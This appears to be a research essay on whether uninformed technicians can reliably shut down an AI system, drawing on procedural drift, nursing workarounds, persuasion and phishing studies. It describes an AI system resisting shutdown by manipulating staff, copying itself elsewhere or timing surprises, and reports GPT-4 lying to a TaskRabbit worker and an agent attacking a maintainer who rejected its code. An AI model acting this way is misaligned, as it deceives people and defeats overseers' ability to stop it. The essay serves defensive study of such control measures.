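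Human reliability analysis seems to be good enough to identify conditions that make a job much riskier, but poor at estimating exactly how much riskier. In *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) still list scarce high-quality data and reliance on expert judgment among the field's main limitations. The NRC has tried to address the data problem with a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, whose documentation includes the human error data behind its estimates. A company that wants to know how its own technicians behave would still have to observe them.

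### Mistakes, shortcuts and opponents

All these figures are for mistakes. Xiao and colleagues define human error as unintentional deviation from what a person meant to do or decide, and Aghaei and colleagues likewise describe the field as the study of unintentional failures. The figures therefore don't cover a technician who ignores the lamp on purpose because it has been wrong before and the customers complain.

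HEART touches on this with a condition for an incentive to use more dangerous procedures, which has a multiplier of 2. That may be about right for someone who is occasionally tempted, but it is far too low for a night shift that has agreed to leave the lamp until morning, because the chance of failure is then close to 100% whatever the base rate was. The tables also don't show how a shift could drift to that point over several years.

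Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, expects an assessment to consider the risk of people acting outside their procedures and training, as well as the effects of human error. It also expects the analysis to cover every human action necessary for safety. To meet both expectations for an unwitting link, the analyst would have to ask the technicians and their supervisors what they actually do when the lamp comes on, without revealing why their answers matter.

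An opponent is even harder to include in the calculation. A base rate of 2% describes how often people fail when circumstances arise more or less by chance, but an AI system acting to avoid shutdown, or a person helping it, would try to choose those circumstances. In the cool rack example, all three technicians fail together about 1.25% of the time because a surprise comes on only one night in ten. If the opponent can make sure that every shutdown comes with a surprise, equally careful technicians all fail together 12.5% of the time.

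## Why do safety procedures decay when their reason is unknown?

People tend to drop a safety step when it takes effort every day and they rarely see it help. Workers who don't know what the step is for have less reason to keep doing it. But ignorance is only part of the cause, because engineers and nurses who know the reason let procedures decay too. Safety researchers call this gradual departure of everyday practice from the written procedure "drift".

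### How a step disappears

Suppose the technician can see the red lamp only from one aisle, so the instructions say to walk down that aisle every hour. One busy night the technician skips a round, and nothing happens. Soon the technician is walking the aisle every two hours, and a new colleague who learns the job by watching assumes that this is the rule. When the colleague is busy, they skip a round too, and the gap grows to four hours, which is half a shift, without anyone having decided that it should.

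Experience then seems to confirm that the walk is unnecessary. If the lamp comes on once in five years on average, a shift that stopped doing the walk would have about an 82% chance of getting through the first year without missing a signal. If some other barrier prevents the harm nine times out of ten when nobody responds, the chance of a year without visible harm is about 98%. The technicians would seem to have good evidence that skipping the walk is safe, but nearly all of it would come from nights when the lamp was off.

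The best-known model of this process comes from *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), which describes work as moving within three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company fails economically; beyond the second, the workload becomes unacceptable; and beyond the third, the boundary of acceptable performance, an accident may happen. Managers push work away from the first boundary by demanding efficiency, and workers push it away from the second by finding easier ways to do things. Both pushes tend to move work towards the third. People also keep trying small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and in doing so they find where they can save money or effort.

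In this model, procedures can decay without anyone being lazy or reckless. The people who write instructions can't foresee every local circumstance, and they often write the rules for one task as if the worker had no others, so in practice people never follow instructions to the letter. Civil servants can deliberately disrupt their own office by following all its rules.

Adding more barriers can make drift harder to notice. If one barrier lapses while the others hold, nothing visibly changes, so the people who let it lapse have no reason to restore it. The safety of their shortcut may also depend on lapses in other departments, which they can't see. Rasmussen gives the example of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, its cargo, passenger numbers, the timetable and the crew's working patterns, each trying to do their own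 job cheaply. Together, these decisions meant that an ordinary variation in one person's work was enough to cause a disaster.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns this account into a computer simulation, in which the organisation drifts towards the boundary as Rasmussen described. This shows that the forces in the model are enough to produce drift, but not that they cause it in real workplaces.

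Rasmussen is sceptical of two common remedies. Safety campaigns counter the pressure for efficiency, but only while someone keeps them going. A wider margin of safety may not last either, because people adapt and use it up. He finds it more promising to make the boundary of safe operation visible to the people working near it and give them a chance to learn how to handle it.

A company that uses a cover story can't teach its technicians where the real safety boundary is, because it has hidden that boundary on purpose. The technicians may instead learn to work quite skilfully within a different boundary, such as the length of time a server can safely run hot.

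### When everyone behaves normally

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Investigators spent almost two years on the case and found no culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook explains the accident partly by what he calls practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He concludes that the people involved behaved much as one would expect.

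Rasmussen explains what pushes practice away from the rules. Snook traces this drift through individuals, groups and the whole organisation, which matters when one group's safety depends on another's. In the data centre, the people who light the lamp may still assume that somebody walks past it every hour, because the procedure requires it. The night shift may assume that somebody would phone if the lamp were urgent. Each group could find its own habits reasonable while relying on the other to do something it no longer does.

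The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, after rubber-like O-rings failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket. A presidential commission found that NASA had been seeing O-ring damage for years, and the commission's report gave the impression that managers had broken rules to keep to the launch schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) recalls that she began with the same assumption. When she checked the most controversial cases against NASA's documents, she found that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules.

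NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters in 1985 after extensive O-ring damage, and a manager then waived it before each remaining flight that year. "Waive" sounded like "ignore" to the commission, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had carried out an extra review and allowed an exception.

Whenever a shuttle came back with damaged O-rings, engineers first treated the damage as a possible sign of danger, then analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical standard, and the next successful flight turned it into a precedent. As more damage appeared, engineers and managers gradually accepted more of it. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers who opposed the final launch had prepared the analyses that supported the earlier launches.

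This kind of drift is harder to detect than technicians making fewer walks down the aisle. An auditor could compare their walks with the written rule and see that they were falling short. At NASA, the official standard had changed along with the practice, so the paperwork was in order. A data centre could do the same by formally changing the interval between walks from one hour to four, and justifying the change in a signed assessment on the grounds that the lamp has never come on.

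Problems with visible costs also took up people's attention. One booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on parachute problems than on the joints, because a booster whose parachutes failed would sink, which was expensive. O-ring erosion had no serious economic consequences before it destroyed a shuttle.

These engineers knew what O-rings were for and what would happen if they failed, so drift can occur even when people know the purpose. Knowing about drift may not prevent it either. Vaughan's book came out in 1996, and NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* calls her work prescient.

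### Three changes at Tokaimura

The 1999 accident at Tokaimura in Japan was the kind that Feynman had feared at Oak Ridge, and the Tokaimura workers lacked an explanation of the hazard. In *U.S. DOE Trip Report of Visit to Tokyo and Tokai-mura, Japan*, Richardson (2000) reports the findings of three nuclear experts he had sent to Japan while US energy secretary. They found that the plant had moved away in stages from its approved process.

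The company JCO was dissolving uranium powder in nitric acid to make a solution for reactor fuel. The uranium contained 18.8% uranium-235, compared with less than 5% in most of the plant's work. A limit of 2.4 kg of uranium per batch and the tall, narrow shape of the storage tanks protected against an accidental chain reaction. In a tank of that shape, many neutrons escape through the sides before they can split another nucleus, so a chain reaction is much harder to sustain.

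| | Where workers dissolved the powder | Where they collected the solution | Who had accepted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original process | Dissolving tank | Safely shaped storage tanks | The government |
| From 1986 | Steel bucket | Safely shaped storage tanks | No formal reviewer |
| Rewritten procedure | Steel bucket | Safely shaped storage tanks, with room for six or seven batches | The company, without the regulator's approval |
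| 1999 | Steel bucket | A wide vessel meant for a later step | Nobody formally |

The bucket saved time, and the company later replaced the dissolving tank with it in the written procedure. That procedure would also have allowed about 15 kg of uranium to build up in the storage tanks, more than six times the batch limit. If workers ever let that much build up, they would have learned that exceeding the limit had no effect, because the shape of the tanks still protected them. The building produced 963 kg of uranium for the same experimental reactor between 1993 and mid-1998, apparently without a chain reaction.

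The final shortcut also removed the protection provided by the storage tanks' shape. The workers poured the solution through a funnel into a vessel about 46 cm across, which was easier and quicker than pumping it into the tanks. But the vessel was supposed to hold one batch at a time, and water in its cooling jacket reflected escaping neutrons back into the solution.

The workers poured in four batches on 29 September. The next morning they added two more, and the chain reaction began while they were pouring the seventh. The vessel then held about 16 kg of uranium. Two of the three workers later died. The reaction lasted about 20 hours, until other employees stopped it by draining the water from the jacket. Many of them received significant radiation doses in the process. According to the IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999), the authorities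 evacuated about 161 people and advised some 310,000 to stay indoors.

JCO officials told the American experts that workers learned the mass limits but were "not trained on consequences of criticality", meaning the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. The experts concluded that the workers had little idea why the limits mattered. That puts them close to an unwitting link. They knew the rule, and probably knew it had something to do with safety, but did not understand the hazard. (There is no sign that JCO gave them a cover story.)

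An explanation would plausibly have stopped the workers. One was holding the funnel and another was pouring, so they had a strong reason to avoid a chain reaction that would harm them first. The comparison with the technician is limited, because someone else would be harmed first if the rack stayed on, and an explanation wouldn't give the technician the same motive.

The job itself also made the limit inconvenient. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999), the official Japanese account, describes a requirement to mix the solution evenly in lots of about 40 litres, each containing 14.5 kg of uranium, or six batches. The investigators judged the procedure for doing this inappropriate. To the workers, a single large vessel must have looked like the obvious way to mix a large lot.

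JCO had also cut staff under pressure from international competitors. No supervisor was present during the operation. Government inspectors had patrolled the building twice since 1998, but nobody was processing uranium during either visit. The Nuclear Safety Commission still names a lack of "risk recognition" as the underlying cause, but it also wants the equipment to limit the volume and mass of the solution, which would protect workers who do not recognise the risk.

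### Two lessons that pull in different directions

Two of the five lessons the American experts drew apply directly to unwitting links. The first is that people who work with such material should understand why the controls are important, as well as follow them rigorously. Japanese officials had asked how far one must prepare for workers who follow no rules at all. The experts' main answer was to improve workers' understanding through training and periodic retraining.

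The second lesson is that a safety analysis that rules out an accident should not rely heavily on what workers do. JCO had told the regulator that a chain reaction was not a credible accident, and the regulator had agreed. The experts believed this conclusion depended largely on workers keeping to the limits. Because the accident was officially not credible, JCO did not have to plan for it. The village did not order people nearby to leave until more than four hours after the reaction started.

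The second lesson holds even if a company applies the first well, because a fully informed technician might still fail. The company therefore shouldn't assume somebody will cut an AI system's power when arguing that the system can't keep running. It needs a plan in case the power stays on.

The experts visited early, and Japanese investigators first entered the accident room on the last day of the experts' visit. Richardson therefore advises some caution about the report's conclusions. The later Japanese inquiry supports the main points about poor understanding and weak control of procedures. Neither investigation could show what would have happened if JCO had explained the hazard and changed nothing else.

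### The cleaner and the freezer

An uninformed person who is trying to help can also defeat a barrier immediately, without any drift. In September 2020, an alarm went off on a freezer at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. The freezer held cell cultures and other specimens from more than 20 years of research and had to stay at about −80°C. According to Gulf News' *$1m suit filed for turning off power to US lab freezer*, the repair crew could not come for a week because of pandemic restrictions. The researchers put a lock box around the outlet and posted a sign that asked people not to move or unplug the freezer and explained how to silence the alarm.

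Three days later, a cleaner heard the alarm and thought somebody had switched off important circuit breakers. He tried to switch them on but misread the panel and switched them off. By the time the researchers found out the next day, the freezer had warmed to about −32°C and most of the specimens were beyond saving. These details come from the university's lawsuit against the cleaning company. When university officials interviewed him, the cleaner reportedly did not seem to believe he had done anything wrong and was "just trying to help".

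The sign explained the noise. Associated Press' *College files $1 million lawsuit over allegations a cleaner turned off* (2023) quotes it as saying "THIS FREEZER IS BEEPING AS IT IS UNDER REPAIR." It also told people not to unplug the freezer, and the cleaner did not unplug it. The part Associated Press quotes does not mention circuit breakers, perhaps because the researchers never imagined that anyone would go to the panel.

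The cleaner was trying to keep the power on, which the researchers also wanted, so his ignorance of what was in the freezer doesn't quite explain what he did. If he had known about the specimens, he might have been even more eager to act. It would have been more useful to tell him that the power was fine, give him a number to call, and instruct him not to touch the panel. A lock on the panel would have protected the specimens whatever he believed.

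This sort of well-meant repair differs from drift, which saves effort, usually builds up over months or years, and spreads as colleagues copy one another. The cleaner took on extra work, once, in response to something unusual. His mistake also did harm within a day, whereas drift can continue for years because it seems harmless.

The technician could fail in either way. Waiting until morning to respond to the lamp, because it always turns out to be nothing, would be drift. Moving the rack's jobs to another machine would be a well-meant repair. A manager who regularly watches the night shift may catch the drift, since it happens on ordinary nights. The repair might not happen until the lamp comes on for a real shutdown, so the company would do better to block job transfers automatically whenever the lamp is on.

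### Nurses who know what the check is for

If ignorance were the main cause of decay, people who understood the reason for a safety step would mostly follow it. Hospital barcode checks are a good test of this, because nurses already know why it matters who gets which drug. In many hospitals, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's label, and a computer compares them with the prescription to check that the right patient is getting the right drug, in the right dose, at the right time and by the right route.

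Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five American hospitals and found 15 types of workaround, or ways to get the job done while skipping a step that is in the way. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on door frames, in supply rooms and on scanners, and some wore several on a sleeve. Others turned off the audible alarms. When the rules required a second nurse to check a high-risk drug, that nurse sometimes confirmed it without looking.

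Records from four of the hospitals covered nearly 308,000 doses. For 10.3% of them, nurses overrode the system and recorded the dose without a confirming scan. This figure measures overrides rather than wrong doses, since a nurse who can't scan a torn label may still be holding the right drug.

Koppel and colleagues identified 31 types of cause, and many had nothing to do with attitude. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Batteries ran down and wireless connections dropped. The pharmacy might send two 20 mg tablets when the system would accept only the barcode of a 40 mg tablet. Some computer carts were too big for patients' rooms, so nurses left them in the corridor and couldn't see a warning that they were about to give a drug to the wrong person.

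Other studies suggest that local conditions matter a lot. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* looked at 2,008 infusions in 16 English hospital trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals. Almost half (47.9%) departed from local policy in at least one way, but the rate ranged from 9.9% in one trust to 100% in another. Nurses' understanding of infusions is unlikely to vary that much, so some of the difference must come from the policies. A trust that requires more paperwork gives its staff more ways to depart from the rules.

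The shortcuts can still be dangerous. After one hospital introduced a barcode system, errors occurred with 13.0% of scanned doses and 19.5% of unscanned ones, according to *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning on medication administration*. The unscanned rate matched the hospital's overall rate before the system. All the potentially harmful errors involved unscanned drugs. Some of the gap may arise because drugs that are hard to scan are also easier to get wrong, but scanning probably made some difference.

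JCO had 105 employees at Tokaimura, including 21 engineers and nine chiefs authorised to take charge of handling nuclear fuel. Some of them should have understood the hazard, yet the company wrote the bucket into its own procedure. The Nuclear Safety Commission found that JCO did not require a safety chief or its chief nuclear fuel technician to approve changes to its manuals. Whoever rewrote the procedure may have understood chain reactions poorly, or may have understood them and trusted the storage tanks. If they trusted the tanks, ignorance would explain the last shortcut better than the earlier ones.

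### Are workarounds always bad?

A nurse who finds a chewed wristband on a patient in severe pain should not withhold morphine until a new wristband arrives. Many workarounds, like this one, keep a badly designed system running, and a hospital that banned them all might become less safe.

Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013), in *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, reviewed 58 studies and found that workarounds can bypass a safety check or hide a fault that managers would otherwise have to fix. Workarounds can also be crucial to providing care, and they show where a system needs improvement. Nurses use them partly for social reasons, such as colleagues' habits and the wish to appear competent. Few of the studies measured the effects on patients, so the review can't establish how often workarounds help.

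This reply is convincing for nurses because a nurse who knows what the scan is for can often protect the patient without it, by asking the patient's name and reading the label aloud. Knowing the purpose doesn't guarantee that nurses will do this, as the barcodes on the door frames show.

A technician who is given a cover story about a cooling fault can devise a workaround that is safe only for that fault. If the breaker is stuck, they might open the rack's doors and point a fan at the servers. That would be a sensible way to protect overheated servers, but it would leave the AI system running. The technician would have no reason to feel uneasy, and a manager who believed the same story would probably praise them.

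Not knowing a step's purpose therefore probably makes workarounds more dangerous, whether or not it makes them more common. The studies of hospitals and NASA don't compare informed workers with uninformed ones, so they don't show how much faster uninformed workers would drift from a procedure. They do show that people will work around a step that is awkward enough, even if its purpose has been explained. A company that wants somebody to check the lamp every hour should first put it where people can see it from their desks.

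### When the shortcut is a chatbot

People who label data for AI developers face similar pressures, and they now have a very easy shortcut. If a platform pays by the task, a worker can earn more per hour by pasting each task into a chatbot, and the answers will often look fine.

In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid a small group of Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a program that recognised machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up, the estimate was about 30% when the researchers gave no instructions about chatbots, and about half that when they asked workers not to use them and made it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste.

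Those figures are now mainly of historical interest because chatbots have become much more capable and more widely used since 2023. The share could well be higher today, though platforms may also have become better at catching chatbot use. The estimates also don't carry over directly to work such as marking the centres of cells or rating two answers, because summarising a text suits a chatbot unusually well.

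The shortcut matters for safety when a developer wants human labels as an independent check on a model. Suppose a model tends to miss veiled threats, and the developer pays people to find those it misses. If the workers pass the messages to a similar chatbot, it will probably miss many of the same threats, and the agreement between the two will make the model look safer than it is. A worker who knows the purpose of the labels can see why a chatbot that is right 95% of the time is no use here, but to a worker who knows only that the task is to sort messages, it looks like a good way to do the job.

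## Can an AI system manipulate such people or bypass them?

An AI system could probably both manipulate uninformed technicians and bypass them. Keeping technicians uninformed protects them from arguments about AI, but a system acting to avoid shutdown doesn't need those arguments. An ordinary work request could be enough, because a technician who thinks the red lamp signals a cooling fault has little reason to refuse it. If the system is already running somewhere else, nobody has to manipulate the technician.

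The evidence for this is indirect. It comes from nurses who received dangerous orders by telephone, from trials of AI persuasion and AI-written scam emails, and from a few incidents in which AI systems recruited people or pressured them.

### What ignorance removes and what it leaves

Ignorance protects people from some bribes as well as from arguments about the stakes. A technician who believes a rack has a cooling fault would see no sense in an offer of $20,000 to leave it running overnight, and would realize that something else was going on. An informed technician would understand the offer and might take it.

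Other approaches don't depend on the stakes. A caller could claim to be the facilities manager as well as blaming a faulty sensor. A customer could beg for ten more minutes to save a week's work. A colleague could say that another outage will cost them their job.

An informed technician could fall for these too, but would see a plea to leave the rack on as a warning sign. They would know that the AI system might need only ten minutes to copy itself elsewhere, and that someone helping it would probably send a message much like this one.

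### Two experiments on nurses

In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment in which a researcher telephoned 22 hospital nurses on night duty. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, the researcher introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department, whom none of the nurses had met, and told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, although the label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. Dr Smith said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived, in about ten minutes. The pills were harmless, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before the patient got any.

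Of the 22 nurses, 21 began to obey, even though hospital rules forbade medication orders by telephone, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and the label showed that the dose was too high. Only one nurse questioned who Dr Smith was.

Eleven years later, Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with an order for an overdose, and only 2 prepared to give it. The samples are small, but the difference from the earlier study is far too large to be chance. Its cause is harder to identify because they changed three things at once. The caller used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, which they also knew, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues.

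The doctor's name seems the least likely explanation, since a familiar doctor should carry more authority than a stranger, though it may also be easier to question someone you know. The familiar drug is a more likely explanation, because a nurse who knows what too much Valium does to a patient has a reason to refuse. With Astroten, the nurses had only the dose limit on the label. Colleagues could have helped by confirming a nurse's doubts or by sharing the responsibility for refusing. Nurses may also have become more willing to challenge doctors by 1977.

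The data centre technician's instruction is like the Astroten label, a rule without an explanation. If knowing the drug made the difference, the company should explain the lamp. If having colleagues to consult made the difference, the company could get much of the benefit by giving an uninformed technician somebody to call. The two experiments can't settle which factor mattered, and both may have helped.

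Hofling's interviews suggest that knowing the drug would not have protected every nurse from the mistake. About half of those who obeyed had not noticed that the dose was over the limit. The rest had noticed, but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. Knowing the drug would probably have helped the nurses who noticed, because they could have judged the dose for themselves, but it would have helped the others less.

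The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if anyone refused. The hospital had a rule against such orders, but everyday practice no longer followed it. A technician whose managers sometimes ring to say "ignore the lamp tonight" would be in much the same position when a stranger rings to say it.

Even knowledge and colleagues together may not be enough to stop people from following a wrong order. Simply Psychology reports a simulation by Delaloye and colleagues (2020), in which 48 medical teams tried to resuscitate a child and an actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong drug treatment. Half of the teams followed the order, though their members understood what they were doing and had colleagues beside them. Teams were more likely to follow it if the actor behaved more hierarchically and the members challenged each other poorly.

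The technician is also at a disadvantage because of being far from the people an escaped AI system might harm, and not even knowing that they are at risk. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Of the 740 volunteers, 43.6% continued to the maximum voltage. Obedience varied with how legitimate the experimenter seemed and how close the volunteer was to the person receiving the shocks.

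A false request would also require less of the technician than Dr Smith's required of the nurses, who had to fetch a drug and walk to a patient with it. The technician would only have to wait, which probably feels less like doing something wrong, though neither experiment tested this.

Asking technicians what they would do is a poor way to find out. Hofling's team described the call to 33 other nurses and student nurses, and 31 said they would refuse. The gap between their answers and what the nurses who received the call did is large, though some of it may be because the people asked were mostly students and at a different hospital.

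### How persuasive are AI systems?

Dr Smith was a human following a script. An AI system can now hold a similar conversation in text, and several recent trials have compared AI systems with human persuaders.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people. Most took a ten-question quiz, either alone or while chatting with a persuader, who was another participant or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers secretly told the persuader to push either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for success.

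Quiz takers chose the answer Claude was pushing 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When the pushed answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with humans. Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, which Liu and colleagues link to people discovering it was unreliable. A technician who receives a single false request has no such chance to learn. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025), in which language models were more likely than human persuaders to increase people's agreement with a position.

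Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much stronger human opponents. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The paper's four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

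AI systems beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. Some returned for another eight hours of practice with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, and still lost by 4.1 points.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Making more factual claims was associated with being more persuasive, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A company could therefore make an AI system less persuasive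 to the technician by limiting how much text can reach them, but the system might still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

These effects fade. Among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That makes the effect less worrying for elections, but an AI system trying to delay a shutdown needs it to last only a few minutes.

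AI does not always win such comparisons. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results vary widely between studies and that context explains much of the variation.

An AI system also needs an opportunity to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a custom-built chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation with people who had used an unmodified chatbot moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In an imaginary vote on a basic income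 of $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion would shift the result by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation.

The hidden arguments had little effect partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to make them. After five weeks, only a third of the users in that group had seen basic income mentioned. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations, but 40% of the group still never saw it mentioned.

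This is reassuring about an AI system that tries to influence the night shift over months of unrelated conversations, but less so about the night of the shutdown. A technician who asks an AI assistant "The lamp is on but the rack is cool, what should I do?" gives the assistant an opening that Velez and colleagues' chatbots lacked.

### Changing an opinion is not getting someone to skip a step

Most of these trials measured opinions or quiz answers. A technician has a standing instruction, a habit of following it and a supervisor who may ask why the rack was still on. None of the trials put anyone in that position, so we can't infer from a 14-point change in someone's view of a policy how often a technician would leave a rack running.

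AI systems can also change what people do, and this doesn't seem to depend much on changing their opinions. Having no opinion about the AI system may therefore not protect uninformed technicians from manipulation. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

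The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was only 0.05. Of the eight strategies in the second study, giving people facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

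The added signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so the AI models mostly got willing people to act. A technician who likes to help customers is also willing, in a sense, to give them ten more minutes. But signing a petition is easy and breaks no rule. The petition study makes it plausible that an AI system could influence an uninformed technician's actions, but it doesn't show how often the system would succeed against a firm instruction.

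Persuading people to give money is a slightly harder test. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21p, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p. The canvassers came from a firm that had been raising money for the charity for seven years.

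### Emails that get people to click

Phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password, are closer to the technician's situation. They reach people at work, often look like routine business, and ask for something the recipient isn't supposed to do. Two recent studies measured how often people clicked on links in emails that an AI had tailored to them personally:

| | Control or generic email | Tailored by AI | Tailored by people |
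|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 101 people | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 7,741 people | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found that fully automated emails did as well as those written by human experts. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger trial at a university, in which AI emails did two and a half times as well as generic ones but less than half as well as emails people had tailored by hand.

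The larger trial probably understates what AI can do. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, an account from the institute behind the study, says the researchers used only simple models on their own computers. The recipients had also received security training and knew they were taking part in a study. Using AI to tailor an email cost about three cents.

The effect of such rates depends on whom an attacker needs to fool. If each recipient independently does what the email asks 10% of the time, an attacker who needs to fool the one technician on duty has a 10% chance of success, while one who needs to fool any one of ten people has about a 65% chance. Adding people who can switch the rack off gives a company some protection, but every person who can switch it back on is another possible target.

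False authority and urgency work in both phone calls and emails. For *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (2024), Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues sent test phishing emails to about 9,000 university employees. AI-written emails worked as well as those written by communications professionals, and one of the most effective kinds appeared to come from the recipient's supervisor. Afterwards, 34 employees who had entered their details told the researchers that the sender's identity, the email's apparent relevance and a sense of urgency had influenced them.

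Suspicion does not always stop people from complying with a request. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of AI-generated voices in telephone scams, cites earlier research by Tu and colleagues in which people often went along with scam calls even though they said they were suspicious. A live call gives them little time to think. A technician may likewise agree to a request that seems odd, especially if the only apparent harm is that a server gets warm.

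The click rates show that AI can write believable workplace messages cheaply. They are not estimates of how often the shutdown would fail, because clicking a link is much easier than departing from an instruction about a breaker.

### When AI systems have recruited or attacked people

The best-known early case appears in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. During a safety test, the model asked a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked, apparently half joking, whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the solution.

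The testers had set up the situation and helped with some of the steps, so the model did not recruit the worker entirely by itself. A CAPTCHA only works if people don't solve it for a program, so the worker was unknowingly part of the barrier. The worker had the right suspicion, but had no way to check the answer and no particular reason to refuse someone who seemed to need help.

AI agents now have more direct ways to find people. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents hire people for physical errands such as collecting a parcel. An agent can give the person a task and a believable reason for it, much as the company gives the technician a lamp and a story about cooling, and the person would have no more reason to question the story than the technician does. The existence of such services is not evidence that agents have used them to defeat a safety measure.

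Another case from that month involved pressure. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice against AI contributors, but he did not give in. It isn't clear how much the agent's human operator had steered it.

Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an AI agent, and knew which rule he was applying and why. This is only one case, but it shows an informed person withstanding pressure from an AI system. He was also easy to attack because his name and past work were public. A company can make such attacks harder by keeping the technicians' names and shift patterns from the AI system, without hiding anything from the technicians.

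### Going round the technician

People protect only the paths that run through them, so even a perfectly reliable technician can't stop a copy of the system running in another building. An unwitting link is also badly placed to notice activity elsewhere, because a story about cooling gives them no reason to look for it. Someone who knew the purpose might wonder why a rack about to be shut off had suddenly become busy, but even they would see little beyond their own aisle. Nobody standing beside a rack could have seen the signals that revealed the Hugging Face intrusion, for instance. Companies should therefore rely on informed people and technical controls, rather than the technician, to monitor the other paths.

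### Defences that don't require knowing the purpose

The evidence for training people to recognise false requests is poor. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of an American health-care organisation over eight months, and concluded that training was of limited value. According to heise online's *Improvement of only 1.7 percent*, the failure rates of trained and untrained staff differed by only 1.7 percentage points, and few people paid attention to the training or finished it. It seems better to give technicians a procedure that protects them even if they believe the caller.

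The first part of such a procedure is to confirm any request through a separate channel. If somebody calls and asks the technician to leave the rack on, the technician hangs up and calls a number printed on a card beside the breaker. The number must not come from the request itself, and the telephone must not depend on any network that the AI system can reach. This gives the technician someone to consult, much as the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study could consult their colleagues.

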